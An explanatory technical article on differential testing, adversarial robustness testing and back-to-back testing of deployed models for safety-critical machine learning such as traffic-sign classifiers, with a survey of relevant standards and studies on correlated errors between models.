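# Differential testing and adversarial attacks in standards for testing safety-critical machine learning

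## Why machine-learning systems are hard to test, and what standards contribute

Differential testing and adversarial attacks are techniques for finding faults in machine-learning systems, which developers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule. In differential testing, a tester runs the system under test and a reference system on the same inputs, then investigates the cases where their outputs differ. In an adversarial attack, a tester or a real attacker searches for a small change to an input that makes the output wrong. Both techniques are useful when nobody has fully specified the correct outputs, which is usually the case for machine learning in cars, aircraft and medical devices. Standards bodies have begun to describe these techniques. *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024), a technical report from the European standards body ETSI,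 covers both.

One example of a machine-learning system is the traffic-sign classifier in a car, which names the sign in a camera picture. The picture is the input, and the name, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50", is the label. The model that maps pictures to labels is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers collect pictures that people have labelled correctly, and a training program adjusts the values until the function's outputs match those labels as often as possible. The developers hold back some labelled pictures as a test set. The model's accuracy is the share of these pictures that it labels correctly once training is finished.

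Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, trained two such classifiers on a public collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes, 39,209 training pictures and 12,630 test pictures. One model started from a large network already trained on general photographs and reached 99.0% accuracy. The other, a smaller model trained from scratch, reached 97.4%. Both are research models built with very limited resources, and the researchers expect car makers' own models to be more robust on average.

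### The test oracle problem

A test needs an input, an output, and a way to decide whether the output is acceptable, called a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. For ordinary software, a specification can serve as the oracle. For a program that squares a number, the specification o = i² gives the correct output o for every input i, and a machine can check the program's results against it.

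There is no such line for stop signs. The smaller of the two German-sign models takes images of 32 by 32 pixels as input. With three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, there are 256 to the power 3,072 possible images, a number with about 7,400 digits. Nearly all of them are meaningless speckle, but those that show a sign, across all variations in light, angle and dirt, are still far too many to label. Nobody has a formula that picks them out, and such a formula could itself serve as the classifier, without any training. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, quote an older remark by Davis and Weyuker that people would not need to write programs of this kind if they knew the correct answers.

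That remark applies only partly to traffic signs. A person who looks at a single picture can nearly always name the sign, so the difficulty is mainly that someone would have to look at millions of them. Barr and colleagues treat human judgement as the last resort, for when specifications and other automatic checks are unavailable. Some pictures, such as one of a sign half under snow, have no good answer even for people. And a classifier with 43 possible outputs will assign one of its 43 signs even to a picture of an advertising board. The training data do not settle what counts as right in that case, so someone has to decide.

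Barr and colleagues also describe imperfect oracles by comparing a real oracle D with a ground truth G that always gives the right verdict. D is sound if everything it passes is correct, or D(a) ⇒ G(a), so an unsound oracle lets faults through. D is complete if it passes everything that is correct, or G(a) ⇒ D(a), so an incomplete oracle raises false alarms. Barr and colleagues write that, in general, no oracle is both sound and complete. An oracle can also be partial, giving no verdict on some inputs. The labels on the 12,630 test pictures are a partial oracle because they give verdicts only on those pictures, where they are reliable apart from labelling mistakes.

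Knowing that an output is wrong does not lead the tester to a faulty line of code. Zhang and colleagues point out that the fault may lie in the data, the training program, or the software library underneath it. Still, the public abstract of ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), a technical report on testing AI-based systems (TR 29119-11), lists the oracle problem as the main challenge.

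### What a test-set score leaves open

An accuracy of 99.0% on 12,630 pictures means about 126 wrong labels. Each error counts equally, so misreading a speed limit of 50 as 60 lowers the accuracy as much as misreading a stop sign as a priority road sign.

The test pictures also come from the same collection as the training pictures, so they can differ from what the camera sees on the road. Zhang and colleagues note that test data usually fail to represent future data fully. The problem is severe for traffic signs because light and weather change, signs get dirty or bent, and the camera ages. Berghoff and colleagues contrast this with medical imaging and border control, where operators can standardise the conditions much more. They also doubt that more data alone would make these models safe to operate.

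A third gap is that testing a model on one picture reveals little about how it handles slightly different pictures. Berghoff and colleagues took pictures that their models already labelled correctly and checked whether the label stayed correct under every change of a given kind, up to a limit. For random noise, rotation and uniform changes of brightness, it did for at least 93.9% of the pictures with either model. When every pixel could change independently by a small amount, the label stayed correct for only about half the pictures with the smaller model and virtually none with the larger one, which had 99.0% accuracy.

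The more accurate model was the more fragile one in that test, and a buyer who compared the two accuracy figures would have had no warning. The test covered only one pair of models, and the researchers attribute some of the differences in their scores to the networks' structure and the resolution of their input images, so the result does not establish that improving accuracy makes a model more fragile. It does show that the accuracy figure cannot be used to measure how a model behaves under disturbance.

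In 2021 Berghoff and colleagues judged that mathematical proof methods, a possible alternative to testing, could not yet handle networks of the size in practical use. They also objected that a proof covers only the properties someone has managed to write down, a limit that more computing power would not remove. Most of the work they surveyed dealt with bounded changes to pixels. Nobody has a formal definition of "still looks like a stop sign", so the missing specification hinders proofs too.

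### Robustness, security and safety

A model is robust if its output stays correct when the input changes in ways that should not matter. A lack of robustness can cause security or safety issues. ETSI describes a security issue as one that lets an adversary violate the confidentiality, integrity or availability of something, and a safety issue as one that may endanger the environment in which the component and its surrounding system operate.

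If the classifier labels a clean stop sign correctly but labels the same sign "priority road" once four stickers are on it, that is a robustness failure, whoever put the stickers there. If passers-by added them for fun, there is no adversary, but the car may still drive into the junction without stopping, which makes the robustness failure a safety failure too. If somebody worked out the sticker positions to fool this model, the danger at the junction is the same, but there is also a security failure, because the attacker has compromised the integrity of an output that the car relies on.

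A wrong label does not necessarily lead to harm, because a car that also has the stop line on its map, or that detects the crossing traffic, may still brake. The wrong label is therefore evidence about a component, and how much it matters depends on the rest of the car. ETSI limits its report to tests of the component but notes that the integration needs testing too.

### The three jobs of a test method

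ETSI divides testing into three jobs. Some techniques generate inputs, oracles determine whether each test passes or fails, and test adequacy criteria measure how thorough the testing has been and can be used to decide when to stop. Zhang and colleagues divide the field in much the same way, but add the sorting of discovered bugs. ETSI recommends using techniques for all three jobs together. A large set of generated images is of little use without an oracle to identify the model's wrong answers, and a run of passes means little if the tester does not know how thorough the tests were.

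Adversarial attacks generate test inputs, and ETSI lists them only for that purpose. Judging the model's output then takes little extra work, because the tester starts from a picture with a known label and makes a change too small to turn it into a different sign, so the old label still applies. This works only for inputs close to pictures that somebody has already labelled, and only if the change does not affect the correct label. If a tester allows changes large enough to turn a 30 sign into an 80 sign, some of the recorded "failures" will be cases where the model was right.

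ETSI's scheme lists differential testing both as a way to generate test inputs and as an oracle, but it is mainly useful as an oracle, for judging outputs. In its original form, for ordinary software, the inputs are random and the reference serves as a pseudo-oracle, a substitute for correct answers that nobody has. For the traffic-sign classifier, a tester can run hours of unlabelled camera footage through two models and send only the disagreements to a person. If both models make the same mistake, the method misses it.

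Neither differential testing nor adversarial attacks can show whether a system has been tested enough. An attack may find nothing because the model is robust or because the attack is weak, and two classifiers may agree over a long run only because the footage is easy. ETSI describes several measures of adequacy and robustness for judging this, but the tester has to set the goal before testing begins.

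### Who writes standards, and which of them contain requirements

Two laboratories could test the same classifier with different attacks and different limits on changes to the input, and get scores that aren't comparable. When Berghoff and colleagues wrote in 2021, research on adversarial attacks had no agreed framework for evaluating robustness, and they called for a standard methodology with concrete test criteria and compulsory checks against those criteria. Standards cannot supply the missing labels, but they can define the vocabulary and the methods, and some kinds of standard can also set a pass mark.

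ISO (the International Organisation for Standardisation) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) work worldwide, and "ISO/IEC" marks the documents they publish jointly. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI adopt European standards. CEN and CENELEC, which covers electrical engineering, work through national representation, while ETSI, which comes from telecommunications, lets its members take part directly. SAE International, an engineers' association with American roots, writes standards for cars and aircraft, and EUROCAE writes them for civil aviation equipment. Their documents do not become European standards in the legal sense, but they matter because industry uses them and regulators can choose to accept them.

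These bodies publish several kinds of document with easily confused names. The table draws on ISO's definitions, ETSI's *Understanding standards*, CEN-CENELEC's *Types of Deliverables* and the European Commission's account of harmonised standards.

| Kind of document | What it is for | Does it contain requirements? | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report (TR) | Explanation, survey data, the state of the art | No, it only informs | At ETSI, the committee that drafted it; at CEN-CENELEC, a simple majority of national members |
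| Technical specification (TS) | Subjects still in development, or without enough agreement for a full standard | Yes | At ETSI, the drafting committee; at CEN-CENELEC, a weighted vote of national members |
| Full standard (international standard, European standard or EN, ETSI Standard) | Settled rules for repeated use | Usually, though some international standards are guidelines | For an ETSI Standard, the whole membership; for an EN at ETSI, the national standards organisations |
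| Harmonised European standard | An EN that the Commission has requested in support of EU law | Yes | As for any EN; the EU's Official Journal must then carry its reference |

A requirement in one of these documents binds a company only if the company claims to conform to that document. Technical reports contain no requirements, so a classifier cannot pass or fail ETSI TR 104 066 or ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, and a car maker that uses neither differential testing nor adversarial attacks does not breach either one. An EN binds standards bodies more than it binds companies, because CEN-CENELEC members must adopt it as an identical national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

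Harmonised standards are also voluntary, but unlike the others, they have a legal effect. If a manufacturer follows one, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer may use another technical solution, but then has to demonstrate compliance some other way. The Commission's list of these standards has headings for medical devices and unmanned aircraft but none for cars.

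For high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's request to the standards bodies ties the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports the Commission's announcement on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard on quality management for such systems. Quality management concerns how a company organises and documents its work, rather than which attacks a tester should run.

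## How differential testing reaches a verdict

Davis and Weyuker published the idea behind differential testing in *Pseudo-oracles for non-testable programs* (1981). A pseudo-oracle is a second program written for the same task as the program under test. If their outputs differ, at least one program is wrong or the task has more than one acceptable answer. Matching outputs give the tester some reason to trust the result, but they don't prove it correct.

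By the mid-1980s, engineers were running pairs of programs in service. In the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, two programs ran on separate microprocessors, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the outputs didn't match. Some engineers wanted to use such pairs for testing as well, because a computer could then check the results of huge numbers of tests without anyone working out the right answers.

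*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes a routine version of differential testing for C compilers, which translate C source code into something a machine can run. Several companies already sold C compilers, so nobody had to write one to serve as a reference.

### The procedure, step by step

The tester starts by choosing a reference model. For the traffic-sign classifier, this could be a competitor's model, the previous release, or a large model that is too slow to run in a car. The reference must do the same task and use either the same labels or labels that the tester can map to the classifier's. Comparing a model with its own converted copy is a special case with different problems.

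The tester next chooses the inputs. McKeeman distinguished seven levels of quality in compiler test inputs, from random characters up to programs that resemble what customers write. Random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, so they tested little else. Images of random noise would be just as wasteful for testing a sign classifier. Recorded camera footage and altered copies of it would work better. The tester can also use the models' gradients to search for inputs on which the models disagree.

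Both systems then run on each input, and the tester must make sure it is cropped and scaled the same way for both. Both models must also stay fixed during the campaign. ETSI points out that a system that keeps learning in operation can give different outputs for the same input at different times, which a tester could easily mistake for a disagreement between the two systems.

After comparing the outputs, McKeeman's test programs sorted the results into four directories: cases where the compiler under test crashed, where it looped endlessly, where some but not all of the tests ended abnormally, and where all the tests finished but their outputs differed. A crash can be judged without a reference because it is never the right answer. If a comparison compiler crashed or looped, the case was discarded because the aim was not to find other companies' bugs.

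Most generated tests were 500 to 600 lines long, more than developers want to read, so another program kept deleting statements and simplifying constants for as long as the problem persisted, often until a few lines remained. This could take 10,000 compilations or more. The equivalent for pictures would be to undo as much of an alteration as possible while the disagreement persists. Grouping the disagreements by pairs of labels would let a reviewer see all the cases of "50" versus "60" together. A person then decides which output is wrong.

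The last step is to keep the useful cases as regression tests, which developers rerun after every change. A picture of a sign goes into the test set with the reviewer's label. McKeeman also kept tests whose correct output nobody had established, using the recorded output as a provisional answer. If a later version produced a different output, either the old or the new one was wrong, so a developer had a reason to investigate. This works better for compilers than for classifiers, because retraining a classifier can change many outputs at once.

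Differential testing exposed new compiler bugs every day that Digital used it, most of them in the comparison compilers. Some differences between compilers were not bugs, because the C standard leaves certain behaviour open and two correct compilers may handle it differently. McKeeman reports that a team with a long list of known bugs does not want a tool that adds to it, and he recommends the method for software whose quality is already under control.

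### When two outputs count as different

Two labels disagree when f(x) ≠ g(x), where f(x) is the label from the system under test and g(x) is the label from the reference. This rule can mislead near a decision boundary. Herbold and Tunkel (2022), in *Differential testing for machine learning*, found cases where one library gave a score of 0.499 and another gave 0.501. Because the cut-off was 0.5, the labels differed even though the computed scores were almost equal.

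To compare scores, the tester needs a tolerance t and counts a disagreement when |s(x) − r(x)| ≥ t, where s and r are the two scores for the same class. Herbold and Tunkel, who were comparing implementations of the same algorithm, set t at 0.001 because smaller differences may come from rounding alone. Two separately trained sign classifiers would differ by more than that on almost every picture, and scores such as 0.93 and 0.88 for "stop" hardly indicate a fault. A more useful tolerance would depend on what the car does with the score.

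A detector has to find the signs in a wide camera picture as well as name them, so its output is a list of boxes with labels. The usual measure of whether two boxes mark the same object is intersection over union, the area that the boxes share divided by the total area that they cover:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

The tester pairs the two detectors' boxes, starting with the best overlap, and accepts a pair if the labels match and the IoU reaches a limit, often 0.5. Any box left without a partner counts as a disagreement. If two boxes of 40 by 40 pixels are offset horizontally by 5 pixels, they share 1,400 pixels and together cover 1,800, so their IoU is 0.78 and they match. For a distant sign with boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, the same offset gives 50 / 150, or 0.33, and the tester reports a disagreement. Under a fixed limit, many of the reported disagreements may concern small signs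 on which the two detectors agree for all practical purposes.

### Alarms from the reference, and errors that nobody sees

Whatever comparison rule it uses, differential testing cannot show which system is wrong when two disagree, and it cannot detect an error when both systems make the same one.

Suppose the system under test and the reference each decide only whether a picture shows a stop sign. On 10,000 pictures, the system makes 300 errors and the reference makes 200. If the errors are independent, meaning that a failure of one model makes a failure of the other no more or less likely, the expected number of shared errors is 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.02 = 6. Because there are only two possible answers, the models agree whenever both are wrong, so comparing their answers would miss those 6 errors and expose the system's other 294. If the models instead shared 150 errors, the comparison would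 expose only 150 of the system's 300.

| Reference | Shared errors | System's errors exposed | Alarms that are the reference's fault | Total alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 errors, independent | 6 | 294 | 194 | 488 |
| 200 errors, 150 of them shared | 150 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| 500 errors, independent | 15 | 285 | 485 | 770 |

When the reference shares 150 errors with the system, the test misses half of the system's faults. The results would still look better to the person reviewing the alarms, because there are fewer alarms and 75% of them point to a real fault in the system, compared with 60% when the errors are independent. The reference with 500 errors is much less accurate, but it exposes nearly twice as many faults as the one with 150 shared errors. Using it means reviewing 770 pictures.

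The tester cannot work out the number of shared errors from the disagreements alone. If the system makes *a* errors, the reference makes *b*, and they share *s*, the number of disagreements is *a* + *b* − 2*s*. With 200 disagreements, the two models made at least 200 errors between them, but the total could be much higher. To estimate the number of shared errors, the tester can label a random sample of the pictures on which the models agree. If there are 150 shared errors among 9,800 agreements, a sample of 500 should contain about eight.

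Differential testing works a little better with 43 kinds of sign, because two models can misread a picture in different ways, and comparing their answers catches those errors.

### Do independently written programs fail independently?

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile, producing 241 true-or-false values for every input. To qualify, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set so that the tests would not filter out common faults.

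All 27 programs then ran on 1,000,000 random inputs. Their outputs were compared with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests, so the experiment was itself a differential test. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

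The faults show how this happens. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Knight and Leveson found that every common fault involved programs from both universities, and they did not think the specification was to blame.

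The experiment targeted N-version programming, in which several programs run side by side and the system uses the majority output. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose the technique, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph attacked the study, calling the programming process casual, the problem small and the 200 qualifying tests inadequate. They also pointed to their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which identical faults were rare.

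Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, well below the rate in the one earlier Los Angeles experiment that allowed a comparison. They found no sign that the newer Los Angeles experiment had tested whether programs fail independently. Its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which in their view left the programmers little room to differ. They also cited a larger NASA study, with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, that had rejected independence too. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, including both Knight and his critic Kelly, published that study in 1991 as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

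Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument on the central point, since independence is a statistical property and their critics offered no statistics on it. One of Joseph's objections does matter for testing. He complained that the study counted any joint failure, even if the programs gave different wrong outputs. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority has still failed to do its job, which is true of a system in flight. But a tester who compares two programs would notice two different wrong outputs. The 1,255 joint failures are therefore an upper limit on the number of inputs where comparing two of these programs would have missed a fault.

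*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) still described fault correlation as debatable. A recent repeat of the experiment, reported in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, further weakens the case for independence. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, using 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 qualifying tests. Across a million inputs, they counted 429 joint failures, where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. This mistake persisted when the agent or programming language changed.

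### How often machine-learning models share errors

Trained models often start from the same public data, whereas programmers at least start from a specification and their own ideas. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show a good deal of overlap.

The study closest to the sign classifier example comes from medicine. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five image-recognition networks of different designs to name skin lesions, and found a set of images that all five got wrong. They then shuffled each network's errors at random across the images 100,000 times, and the real set was significantly larger than chance would produce. The networks shared their training data, which makes shared errors more likely, but the same is true for developers who build on the same public collection of sign pictures.

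Cino and colleagues also showed 190 of the difficult images to six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the dermatologists' agreement with the recorded diagnoses was 0.08, compared with 0.61 for a control group of easier images. Poor image quality explained part of the low agreement. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the recorded diagnoses, which is hard to rule out when experts do so badly. Differential testing doesn't flag such images, and when two models disagree about a similar one, the person asked to decide may not know the answer either. A blurred traffic sign at dusk could pose the same problem, though most signs are much easier to read than a skin lesion.

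*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models tested on about 14,000 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 33%. Among 349 models tested on about 12,000 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% for guessing. A fair share of joint failures would therefore still show up as disagreements, but a much smaller share than a tester who assumed independence would expect.

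More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with another measure that corrects for chance. If this trend holds for image models, a tester who replaces a mediocre reference with an excellent one will have fewer false alarms but may also expose fewer faults. Choosing a reference from another company is sensible but does not solve this problem, since Kim and colleagues estimate that, in the smaller group, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points.

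For image classifiers, researchers often use a measure called error consistency, which *LAION-C* (2025) explains. It starts from the share of pictures that both classifiers get right or both get wrong, c, and the share e that their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

In the stop-sign example, e is 0.9512, so κ is 0 with 6 shared errors and 0.59 with 150. *LAION-C* reports κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 for vision models compared with people. At the example's error rates, that range would correspond to roughly 43 to 116 shared errors, so even human labels are not a fully independent reference.

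### Disagreements without a fault

Shared errors produce too few alarms, but differential testing can also produce too many when the reference is meant to be identical to the system under test. Herbold and Tunkel studied whether one machine learning library's version of an algorithm could serve as the pseudo-oracle for another's. They used four popular libraries written in four programming languages: Scikit-learn, Weka, Spark MLlib and Caret. Their study tests the training software, not a particular trained model.

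Herbold and Tunkel had difficulty even finding comparable algorithms. The libraries had many algorithm names in common, but 47 algorithms existed in only one library. When several libraries offered the same algorithm, its settings rarely corresponded, and the defaults never matched across all the implementations. They left out decision trees, one of the best-known methods, because no two versions could be set up alike. They ended up with 14 groups of algorithms that should behave identically according to the documentation, which gave 87 pairs.

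They trained each pair on four small data sets and compared the results on both the training and the test half, making 696 comparisons. At least one predicted class differed in 457 comparisons (65.6%). Scores were available for 432 comparisons and differed in 313 (72.4%). Some of these algorithms use randomness, so small differences are normal, but algorithms without randomness also gave different results. No two implementations of the linear support vector machine, a standard method, gave the same results.

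Herbold and Tunkel could not tell whether any of these differences was a bug, because that would have required knowing each library about as well as its core developers do. A more lenient rule raises an alarm only if the overall pattern of predicted classes differs by more than chance would explain. This rule cut the number from 457 to 67, but they estimated that chance could account for about half of those. The rule would also miss any bug that affects only a few inputs.

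They do not dispute that the method works for deep-learning libraries, where other researchers have used it to find real errors. Users of these libraries define every layer of the network and every training setting, so they can run the same network on two libraries. Before testing starts, a tester should establish how much two correct systems would differ.

### Majority voting among three or more models

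The obvious way to settle a disagreement among three models is a majority vote. McKeeman suggested ranking compilers in a similar way, by counting how often each departed from the majority over a million tests. Developers whose compiler was in the minority could either fix the bug or prove the majority wrong.

Voting improves reliability on average, even when errors are correlated. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, while three programs with a vote failed on about 0.4 in 10,000. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 programs, and the mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. This second result somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all individual failures and was easy to outvote. When two programs in a group shared the common geometrical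 fault, the vote could still fail on 419 inputs.

For example, suppose three models each err on 300 of 10,000 pictures, again with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 26 pictures. If all three models fail on the same 150 hard pictures and only their remaining errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 157. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring the actual gain from voting as a share of the gain expected under independence. Here voting avoids 143 errors out of an expected 274, or 52%. Adding more models that fail on the same 150 pictures would hardly help, because the majority would still get those pictures wrong.

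A majority vote is more dangerous as a test oracle than as a safety net, because it can mark the only correct model wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority of 15 language models answered 84.3% of its legal questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5%. A tester who used the majority as the answer key would have marked that model wrong on at least 6.2% of the questions even though it was right. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes didn't show which one. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

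The same thing can happen with successive releases of a sign classifier. If two older versions misread an unusual temporary speed limit and the new version reads it correctly, the vote marks the new version as wrong. Developers who trust the vote would then retrain the new version to misread the sign as the older ones did.

Researchers have tried more refined voting schemes. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives some votes more weight than others, and *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) examines three voting strategies on every combination of seven detectors, using pictures from a driving simulator. Weights can help if they reflect how reliable each model is on each kind of sign, but setting them requires labelled pictures, and no weighting can recover a right answer that none of the models gave. For testing,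 it is safer to have a person review any split vote, including one that favours the system under test by two to one.

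## Comparing a trained model with its deployed version

When two separately built models disagree, either may be wrong. Before a model goes into a car or an aircraft, developers can compare it with a closer reference, the same model as it came out of training. Engineers change the trained model in several ways before it runs on the vehicle's computer, but its behavior should stay the same apart from small numerical differences. A larger disagreement therefore suggests a problem with the changes rather than a weakness in the reference. Standards usually call this comparison back-to-back testing. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, uses the term, the draft ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 has a clause on deployment, and aviation has its own rules on implementing a trained model.

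This comparison can only find errors that arose after training. If the trained model reads a snow-covered 30 sign as 80, a faithful deployed version does the same. Such shared errors are not a problem here, because the comparison is only meant to check whether the deployed version matches the trained model.

### Why the two versions are not identical

Developers usually train a model on powerful graphics processors (GPUs), using a software framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. The vehicle's computer may need a different framework, so a converter replaces each operation with its nearest equivalent, which can differ in details such as how it pads the edges of a picture. Jiang, Banna and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Practices of Deep Learning Model Reengineering*, studied 348 defects in 27 open-source projects that reuse or rebuild existing models. They list the portability of operations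 among the four main challenges.

A compiler then turns the model into code for a particular chip. It merges operations and rearranges calculations to save time. These changes would not affect the result in exact arithmetic, but on a computer they can change its last digits.

Many models also have to be made smaller for deployment. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32, which cuts the memory for the weights to a quarter. Eight bits allow 256 values, so if the weights lie between −1 and 1, the values are about 0.008 apart and rounding changes each weight by up to 0.004. Pruning removes weights or whole neurons that seem to contribute little. Both methods change the function that the model computes, so some difference from the trained model is expected, and the tester has to decide how much is acceptable.

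Even an uncompressed model can give different results on two chips, because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep about seven digits in the common 32-bit format, but a neuron connected to every value of a 32-by-32 colour picture adds up 3,072 products. Different chips split such a sum among many small processors in different ways, so they add the products in different orders and can get different results, neither of which is a fault.

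### Running the test

*An Experience Report on Machine Learning Reproducibility* (Banna, Chinnakotla and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team rebuilt YOLO, a family of object detectors, in TensorFlow. The original used the Darknet framework. The same procedure works for a converted sign classifier.

The tester first loads the same trained weights into both versions, then gives them identical inputs. Retraining the new version instead would not work, because the same model trained on the same schedule in two frameworks can end up with different weights and noticeably different accuracy. The software that crops and scales the images needs a separate test, with any random steps fixed.

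Next, the tester compares the outputs of every layer, starting from the input, and looks for the fault in the first layer where they differ by more than a tolerance. This comparison matters because mistakes in using a framework often cause no crash. Banna and colleagues found many of theirs only after the finished model was less accurate than it should have been, and they spent several months debugging.

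Some deployment software makes this step difficult. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffGAN* that TensorFlow Lite and ONNX's inference software, both common for quantised models, typically give access only to the final output. To see the output of an earlier layer, a tester can convert a copy of the model that stops at that layer, but the converter may optimise the copy differently from the full model.

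Choosing the tolerance is difficult because later layers can magnify a small difference. *Subgraph-Oriented Testing for Deep Learning Libraries* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of two common operations on a CPU and a GPU. The first operation's results differed by 0.00002, below the usual alarm threshold, and the second's did not differ when its inputs were identical. When the output of the first fed into the second, the difference grew to 0.17, about 7,500 times as large. Testers therefore still have to run the whole model, even if they check each layer separately and find only tiny differences.

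A reasonable starting point for setting a limit on rounding differences is to run the unconverted model on two working chips and measure how much their results differ. Quantisation causes much larger differences, so a limit tight enough to catch a subtle conversion error would flag almost every layer. It helps to convert the model first and quantise it afterwards, comparing results after each step. The final check is to count the test pictures whose predicted label has changed.

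### When a small error changes the label

Suppose the original model gives a picture a score of 2.31 for "speed limit 50" and 2.28 for "speed limit 60", and all other signs score much lower. In the deployed version, each score can differ from the original by up to 0.02. In the worst case, the first score falls to 2.29 and the second rises to 2.30, so the label changes to "speed limit 60".

If the original scores are 0.5 apart, the same errors can narrow the gap only to 0.46, so the label stays the same. In general, the label cannot change if no score moves by more than *t* and the two highest scores are more than 2*t* apart.

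This rule helps separate rounding from real faults. With an error limit of 0.02, a changed label on a picture with a gap of 0.03 may be due to rounding alone, though the car still gets a different answer. If the gap is 0.5, errors within the limit cannot change the label, so either the limit is wrong or the conversion has a bug. The rule works only if the limit holds for every input, which a tester cannot know from measuring errors on a sample.

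### Equal accuracy with different answers

Counting changed labels can reveal what an accuracy figure hides. Suppose the original model labels 95% of 10,000 test pictures correctly. After quantisation, 80 of its correct answers become wrong and 80 of its wrong answers become right:

| | Deployed version right | Deployed version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 9,420 | 80 |
| Original wrong | 80 | 420 |

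The deployed version is right on 9,420 + 80 = 9,500 pictures, so its accuracy is still exactly 95%, but at least 160 labels have changed. The number could be as high as 580, because the two versions may give different wrong labels to the 420 pictures they both get wrong.

Whether this matters depends on which answers changed. If the 80 new errors are spread over all 43 signs and are mostly on blurred pictures, the quantised model is probably about as useful as the original. If 60 of them are on stop signs, the car has become more dangerous, and the 80 corrected answers elsewhere do not make up for it. Evidence that developers collected on the original model, such as hours of test driving, no longer applies to the pictures whose answers changed. The tester should report the new errors separately for each kind of sign, alongside the overall accuracy.

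### Bugs in the libraries and compilers

Some mismatches come from bugs in frameworks and compilers, which every developer who uses the software inherits. Two early tools, CRADLE (2019) and LEMON (2020), ran whole models on several libraries and compared the results to find such bugs. CRADLE used existing models, and LEMON altered models to make new ones. The faulty operation is hard to find in a whole model, since those that Xie and colleagues examined had 339 operations on average. Testing single operations makes the fault easy to find but misses the magnifying effect described above. Xie and colleagues instead tested 728 short sequences, averaging six operations, that often occur in real models. They found 18 precision bugs in PyTorch. Five earlier tools had together reported 143 problems in PyTorch, only four of which concerned precision.

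Comparing two chips can also fail to show which part of the software is at fault. In one case from *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026), TensorFlow accepted a negative setting on a CPU but raised an error on a GPU. PyTorch uses the same GPU library and behaved consistently on both chips, so the researchers concluded that the fault was in TensorFlow. In all, they reported 26 bugs in the two frameworks, and developers have confirmed 18.

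Compilers need particularly close testing. Li, Li and colleagues examined 296 problems that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority between April 2024 and April 2025 (*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, 2026). The compiler accounted for 138 of them, and 57 of those caused a compiled model to give wrong outputs without any crash or warning. One such bug kept OLMo, a large language model, from training properly.

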